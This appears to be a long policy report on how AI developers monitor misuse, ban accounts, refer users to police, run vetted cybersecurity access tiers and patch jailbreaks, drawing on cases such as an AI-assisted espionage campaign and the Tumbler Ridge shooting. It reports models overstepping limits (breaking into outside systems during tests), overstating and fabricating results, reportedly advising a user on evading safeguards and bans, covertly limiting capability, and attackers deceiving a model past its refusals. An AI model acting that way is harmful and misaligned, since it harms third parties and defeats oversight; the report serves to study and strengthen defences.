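Monitoring starts with software because there are too many conversations for people to read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders.

Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer review. The penalties in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* range from a warning to an account ban, depending partly on the severity of the violation and the user's history of violations. When it bans a user, OpenAI may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, and notifies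 the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Anthropic has a team that investigates the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's steps: detect the activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it if possible, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share the findings with governments and others where relevant. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year or so. It had banned others too, but knew enough about only these to analyse them thoroughly.

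Privacy limits how companies monitor usage and share what they find. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and makes them work within secure systems. Summaries that hide individual users protect privacy better, but they can also hide misuse by a single user. A company's logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, even to warn others.

Detection also depends on retention, because a company can only search conversations it still has. If a hypothetical developer deletes every conversation after 30 days, it will never have two worrying questions on file from someone who asks one every five weeks. It also can't apply a new detection rule to last year's traffic. Keeping conversations for longer would solve both problems, but it would also expose every other user's private conversations to leaks and misuse for longer.

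### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

Anthropic detected the espionage operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it determined the operation's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It made the case public in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

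Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of the requests, which at times came at several per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up.

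The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its training to refuse didn't stop them. Monitoring, which is meant to catch what inner layers of protection miss, eventually detected their sustained activity. But by then the group had stolen data, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access to victims' networks. Banning Claude accounts couldn't remove that access. Only the victims could shut the intruders out, so telling them was probably the most useful thing Anthropic did for them.

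The bans' effect on the other targets is harder to judge, because some of the attacks would have failed anyway and the group could have carried on with another company's model or with none. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. It didn't say when the operation began, but MITRE, which maintains a public database of attackers' methods, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, the campaign ran undetected for about two weeks at most.

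There are also reasons to be careful with Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical indicators, the traces of an attack that other defenders could look for on their own networks. MITRE attributes the campaign more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus" actor. Otherwise it follows Anthropic's version closely, so it adds little independent confirmation. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work doesn't measure how much difference Claude made. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on standard tools, so it might have managed much the same with more people and time. The basic facts are probably right, since Anthropic was admitting that its own product had helped spies, but outsiders can't check the numbers.

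Banning this group did not stop others from working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the group's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model on a customer's account. One stolen key was used to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Banning the account works badly in such cases because it belongs to a legitimate customer and the thief may have other keys. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, either because their stronger safeguards prevented it or because the company's monitoring missed it.

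### Tumbler Ridge

According to DW, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI banned it. The company considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it. About a dozen employees took part in that debate, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which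 cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. The news site Seek Your Sounds reported that, according to the provincial government, the company met with provincial officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account, then asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

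In September the magazine *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. ChatGPT also reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). OpenAI also faces several lawsuits over the shooting.

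### Why OpenAI did not tell the police

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" on the account. OpenAI also argued that referring too many people does harm, because police visits are distressing. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

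The worry about over-referral is legitimate, because very few people who talk about violence commit it. Suppose that reviewers find 1,000 accounts disturbing and that five of the users would go on to attack somebody:

| Invented figures | People referred | Would-be attackers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Flexible threshold | 400 | 4 | 396 |

The flexible threshold gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but it also means referring 377 more people who would never have hurt anyone. Many people would accept that trade for mass shootings, at least if the police handled the visits well. The trade looks worse if officers get so many referrals that they stop taking them seriously, or if users in distress learn not to confide in anybody.

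OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that they now recognise that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI "would refer" the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

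According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months" earlier, probably before the attack. She doesn't mention any review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to this one in time, if OpenAI had kept the conversations. Any developer that loosens its referral rule ought to consider reviewing its recent bans, starting with the most serious.

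Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had up to eight months, but they would have needed grounds to act. OpenAI's decision left the judgement entirely with a company that could do little more than close an account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, described the apology as "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", and had already called for a national reporting threshold for AI companies.

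OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give under-18s less practical information about weapons, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. This last change lets monitoring affect the next answer before a reviewer sees the chats, so it could reduce the help a dangerous user gets even if OpenAI never bans them.

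Anthropic also seems to refer users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks in late 2026 and says the company has published no threshold for making them.

### The gaps that NIST found

NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It lists unsolved problems rather than giving guidance, and many of the entries are the opinions of anonymous participants. But the workshops took place in April and May 2025, before either company banned anyone in these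 two cases, so those opinions were not formed with hindsight about them.

Misuse comes under security in this scheme. Yet the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically for security is that an AI system might behave deceptively when it knows that someone is monitoring it. The problems that hindered Anthropic and OpenAI are spread over other headings:

| Gap in AI 800-4 | The two cases |
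|---|---|
| Usage data do not settle what a user intends | The spies disguised their purpose, and OpenAI's reviewers had to judge whether violent talk was a plan |
| It is unclear what to do once monitoring finds something | OpenAI's staff debated whether to call the police |
| Organisations lack good ways to share information about incidents | OpenAI had to ask provincial officials how to reach the RCMP |
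| Developers disclose little about how they respond to violations | OpenAI has published a total for police referrals but no breakdown |

The easiest of these gaps to close is the lack of a list of police contacts, which costs almost nothing to fix. Working out what people intend from what they type is much harder, and may never be reliable for those who lie or haven't made up their minds. Human review is hard to scale. Rao and colleagues report concerns that people cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems, and that keeping them involved is expensive. They also note that companies have little incentive to report incidents, though some new laws require it.

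### Is detection mitigation?

Detecting misuse does not by itself make harm less likely or less severe, as mitigation must, except by deterring people who know that the company is watching. It produces information, and the benefit depends on what somebody does with it:

share of harm prevented = share detected in time × share of those cases where the response works

If monitoring catches 90 per cent of dangerous users in time but the response works for only 10 per cent of them, the two together prevent 9 per cent of the harm. Anthropic was weaker on timely detection, since it detected the spies after some intrusions had succeeded. OpenAI had plenty of time to respond but closed only one account. Better classifiers would have helped in Anthropic's case but made hardly any difference in OpenAI's.

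Monitoring, bans and the work that remains afterwards also correspond to different NIST outcomes:

| | Espionage campaign | Tumbler Ridge | Nearest NIST outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects misuse | After a handful of intrusions | Eight months before the attack | MEASURE 3.1, MANAGE 4.1 |
| A ban limits further harm through an account | Cut off the accounts Anthropic had identified | Closed one account but missed another | MANAGE 4.1 |
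| Harm and other routes remain | Stolen data, access to networks, other models | The second account, and means of violence that need no chatbot | MANAGE 2.3, MANAGE 4.3 |

In MEASURE 3.1, NIST asks organisations to keep track of existing, unanticipated and emerging risks, and usage monitoring is well suited to this. Each detected case of misuse is evidence that refusals or classifiers failed, and a developer can use these cases to estimate how often they fail. The estimate will be too low, because it leaves out the cases that monitoring also missed.

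MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk. It applies to Anthropic's case, because Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented attack of its kind and improved its cyber classifiers afterwards. It applies less well to OpenAI's case, because OpenAI already knew that users might plan violence and had a written procedure for it. The weakness was in that procedure, so it falls under MANAGE 4.1, which covers monitoring and incident response after deployment.

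MANAGE 4.3 asks organisations to tell affected communities about incidents. Anthropic could do this because the traffic showed whom the spies were attacking. OpenAI had no identified victim to warn in June 2025, so the police were the only sensible people to tell. Whether the flagged account was an "incident" is also debatable, since nobody had yet been hurt. In the Playbook, NIST also suggests sharing information about near-misses and attack patterns, including with organisations that run similar systems. That would help with users who move to another provider after a ban, but sending a person's name and private conversations to a competitor is far more intrusive than sharing an attack pattern.

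Monitoring can therefore mitigate harm to some people and only record the failure to protect others. The companies that the spies had already broken into learned through Anthropic's monitoring that its safeguards had failed, and got a chance to limit the damage. The monitoring may also have prevented intrusions at targets the group hadn't yet reached. OpenAI's monitoring provided no identifiable mitigation for the people killed in Tumbler Ridge.

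OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The total shows that OpenAI refers some users to the police, but not whether it does so more often than in June 2025. To judge whether the response works, outsiders would need to know how quickly OpenAI made the referrals, how many the police found worth pursuing, and how many people later committed violence after being flagged but not referred.

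## Access tiers for cybersecurity: who gets a model with fewer restrictions

With trusted access, a company checks users beforehand, instead of waiting for signs of misuse as it does with a ban, and gives approved users a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built elaborate trusted-access tiers for cybersecurity, where refusing every dangerous request would also stop much of the work that keeps software safe.

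Security staff must find a flaw in a program before they can fix it, and they often have to write an exploit, a working attack that proves the flaw is serious. Criminals also find flaws and write exploits, but they don't fix the flaws. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer or an intruder. A classifier receives the same words in both cases, so it helps to know who sent them. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help growing a dangerous virus, but many security staff find and exploit flaws every day as part of their job, so blanket refusals block more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology.

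### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable cybersecurity model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that month, so that model was almost certainly GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme offered verified users fewer interruptions, and security teams could request an invitation to use an even more permissive model. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

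In April, OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

OpenAI reorganised the programme in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the outer safeguards that screened cybersecurity requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gave access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

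| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue is meant for more routine work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Removing the outer safeguards made hardly any difference for advanced requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse almost all of them. OpenAI had to train a different model to help with those requests, so a criminal who got into a Red account would gain far more than one who got into a Blue account.

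GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol mostly in which requests it refuses rather than in skill. It was better than Sol at some tasks, but Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws and on the standard version of a hard exploit-writing test.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI gave the public access behind stronger safeguards and at first reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers. It planned to extend this to Blue users afterwards. By the end of November it had done so only for Blue users inside organisations that also had Red approval, as OpenAI explains in its help pages:

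| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in Red-approved organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
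| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. An independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks therefore gets the same GPT-6.2 as everybody else.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that finds exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI started with a small number of customers because of concern that the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).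 OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

Applicants for Daybreak have to describe their work and may have to prove who they are. Only an administrator can submit an organisation's application. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for customers. They also have to turn on the reduced refusals, which are off by default.

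OpenAI can also restrict access further for accounts it considers high-risk by switching on Astra's stricter refusal boundary. Its monitoring takes in more context from those users' conversations. A security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly flags could lose useful help.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but at first withheld it from the public. The company thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that general release would have to wait for safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage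 credits.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had tested the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding these flaws helps defenders a great deal, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it.

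On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share a base model but have different safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Less than three months before the public release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). US export controls soon interrupted access to both models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and then released versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to the release list in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

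Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which at first gave security professionals fewer blocks on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In August it announced wider access to Mythos 5 for defenders and a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software, in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it reorganised the verification programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December:

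| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

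An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. Organisations in this tier must also attest that they run background checks and use devices they control.

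A freelancer can now use a newer version of the model that Anthropic released to about 50 organisations in April. The freelancer has less freedom than those organisations because Defense Access does not cover writing attack tools. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic.

The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The usual biology classifiers still apply, even to a team with Specialized Access. Anthropic vets life scientists separately for exemptions from those classifiers, and the ASL-3 standard requires such exemptions to come with controls that give equivalent assurance.

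| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What approval changes | Fewer refusals, plus specialised models in Red | Fewer blocks, plus access to Mythos |
| Open to individuals | Blue only | Defense Access only |
| Tightest access | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval | Specialized Access, with US government involvement |
| Login security | Hardware keys for individuals | Multi-factor login; phishing-resistant in the upper tiers |
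| Records of use | Kept by default | Kept, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Work for customers | Through a separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service |
| Published scale | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (April plan) | More than 200 companies and governments in Glasswing (June) |

Anthropic presumably trusts the organisations it exempts from record-keeping more than most, but if one of them misuses the model, Anthropic will have no past conversations to search.

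### The group that guessed an address

Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A small group in a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. About two weeks later the group still had access, though it had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

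Anthropic's vetting of its Glasswing partners did not stop the group, which came in through a supplier. The lack of biological classifiers on contractors' rating platforms was a similar weakness. In both cases, Anthropic had concentrated on customers and given too little attention to people working on its behalf. The seat limits and background checks it now requires of customers would not have closed the supplier route either. The harm seems to have been small, but Anthropic's controls were not the reason for the group's restraint.

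### Which of NIST's responses this is

By withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic avoided the risk that members of the public would use it to attack somebody. They could still become victims, because a partner or an intruder could misuse the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it switched from avoiding the risk of public use to mitigating it with classifiers. OpenAI avoids less of this risk, because it lets anybody use Astra behind standard safeguards and withholds only its specialised models from the public.

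Identity checks, login rules and monitoring mitigate the risk of giving vetted users access. The checks make it less likely that a user is a criminal, and users who have proved their identity have more reason to follow the rules. Seat limits reduce the number of accounts that could be misused. It is much harder to know how much these measures lower the risk. OpenAI's completion rates show how much more help a vetted user gets, which helps outsiders judge the harm a wrongly admitted user could do more than how often such users are admitted. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", so it has knowingly accepted some of the remaining risk.

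Anthropic also uses contracts to transfer some of its legal risk to customers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's Commercial Terms that requires customers to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over use that violates its policies and to pay any resulting judgment.

Suppose an employee of a security firm uses Claude to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Anthropic. Under this clause, the firm would have to pay if Anthropic lost. That may encourage the firm to supervise its staff, but it would not restore the hospital's computers, and the patients were never party to the contract. The clause also protects Anthropic only to the extent that the firm can pay. If a thief had used the firm's account instead, lawyers could dispute whether the clause applied.

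Vetting users also does not stop a model from causing harm when no user is malicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In a comparable incident at OpenAI, agents being tested on writing exploits broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

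These incidents happened in testing, not at vetted customers. But the models in Anthropic's tests ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, and customers in the higher tiers also use models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to isolate the model and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions. It has also worked on the model's own behaviour. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement on that particular failure, though a simulation may lack some of the things that would lead a model to do this on a real network.

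### Who counts as a defender

A common objection is that two companies now decide who can use the best tools to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI seems to share this concern. It wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

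OpenAI uses objective criteria and automates the checks on applicants. This works fairly well for confirming identity but less well for the upper tiers, where OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a person has to judge.

Anthropic is more open about using judgement. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access and the risk that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible but partly political, and the US government helps to review applications for the highest tier. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid may therefore depend on the US government's cooperation. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days,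 but reapplying to the same company is a weak substitute for the appeals process that NIST asks for in MANAGE 4.1.

Unless a company gives a less restricted model to everyone or no one, somebody has to decide who gets access. An independent body could be better placed than the company to make that decision. Anthropic has suggested such a body as a possible home for large cybersecurity projects, and it could also decide on access.

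Unequal access is a related problem. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, while a small clinic with old software had to wait. Billions of people use the browsers and operating systems that these companies maintain, so the clinic still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. It benefits less if its weak point is a booking system that only a few clinics use. Glasswing's confidentiality agreements also restricted what partners could share until May, when Anthropic loosened them after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Anthropic said partners had asked for the confidentiality.

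OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company tries to reach smaller organisations through the security firms that already protect them. This is probably more useful to a small clinic than its own account, since the clinic may have nobody who could use one. Both companies expect attackers to get similar capabilities from other models, so early access gives defenders an advantage only if the fixes reach people before attackers catch up.

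The more accounts a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one will be stolen. Suppose that each account has a one in 1,000 chance of theft per year, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 5,000 accounts, it is over 99 per cent. A large programme therefore has to assume that at least one account will be stolen, and limit what the thief can do and for how long.

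Both companies have tightened their login rules for this reason. OpenAI has required hardware keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier on 15 December. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a stolen key that worked for roughly three weeks. Weekly replacement would have cut that to a week at most, unless the thief could steal the new key too. A week is still a long time for a thief to have access to a model that can write exploits in hours, which is a good reason to let the lower tiers grow while keeping the upper ones small.

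## The withdrawal and patching of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic assumes that people will keep finding jailbreaks for its models, so its safeguards depend on how quickly it can patch them. Each patch blocks everyone who was using that jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government intervened before Anthropic had patched one. An export-control order led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users three days after its release. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

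### From one report to a new classifier

A patch starts with a report of a jailbreak, which may come from a bounty hunter, an outside tester or the developer's own monitoring. A language model then writes many variations of the jailbreak, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The developer retrains its classifier on these variations together with harmless text, checks that the new version catches the attack without blocking too many harmless requests, and deploys it.

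Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to looking for a perfect defence. They gave each defence a few successful examples of six kinds of jailbreak, then measured how often new attempts got through. Fine-tuning the classifier that screens prompts worked best. After a single example of each kind, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

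Much of the improvement came from the generated variations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used up to 1,000 variations for each kind of jailbreak.

Anthropic tried the method on its own data before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It took about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its early classifiers, split them by date, and trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because a real patch has to block attacks that come after it. But the later attackers had no chance to adapt to the new classifier, because they had never tried to get past it.

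Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deployment could add days. If deployment took three days, the patch would go live about 75 hours after the report, and instant retraining would save less than an hour. The jailbreak could go unreported for much longer. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, for instance through slower checks or human review, but the developer has nothing to retrain on if nobody notices the jailbreak.

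Patches can also increase false positives. In Anthropic's test, the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought training on more harmless biology would probably correct this. If every patch added the same 3.6 percentage points and nobody corrected for it, five patches would double the original rate.

Peng and colleagues wrote that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, because the developer can learn from the early failures. Rapid response may not be enough by itself where a single answer could cause substantial harm. Cybersecurity falls between these cases, since most attacks take many steps but one working exploit can let an intruder in.

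### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still be some way from anything dangerous.

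A bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent the model single harmful requests, both plainly worded and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It therefore required customers to let it keep all Fable traffic for 30 days.

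*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that it reversed the policy by 10 June after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". A covert limit may lead users to conclude that the model is bad at the task, whereas users who are told that Opus 4.8 has answered can rephrase the question or complain.

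### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). According to an earlier Fortune report (2026), it isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

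Officials tried for hours early on 12 June to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model but failed, according to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

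The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

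The order did not bar Americans, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not exempt them. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models down for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government's objection is harder to establish. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. By 30 June Anthropic was stating as fact that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Fortune also mentions reported worries about unauthorised Chinese access. According to The Decoder, a source told Axios that the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the government's relationship with Anthropic, and that officials saw a "lack of seriousness" in how the company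 had handled the release. These last two explanations rest on press reports and anonymous sources, so they deserve less weight.

An export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals could have used the bypass too, and the order as written let Americans keep using the model. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments, or if they expected Anthropic to have to shut the model down completely.

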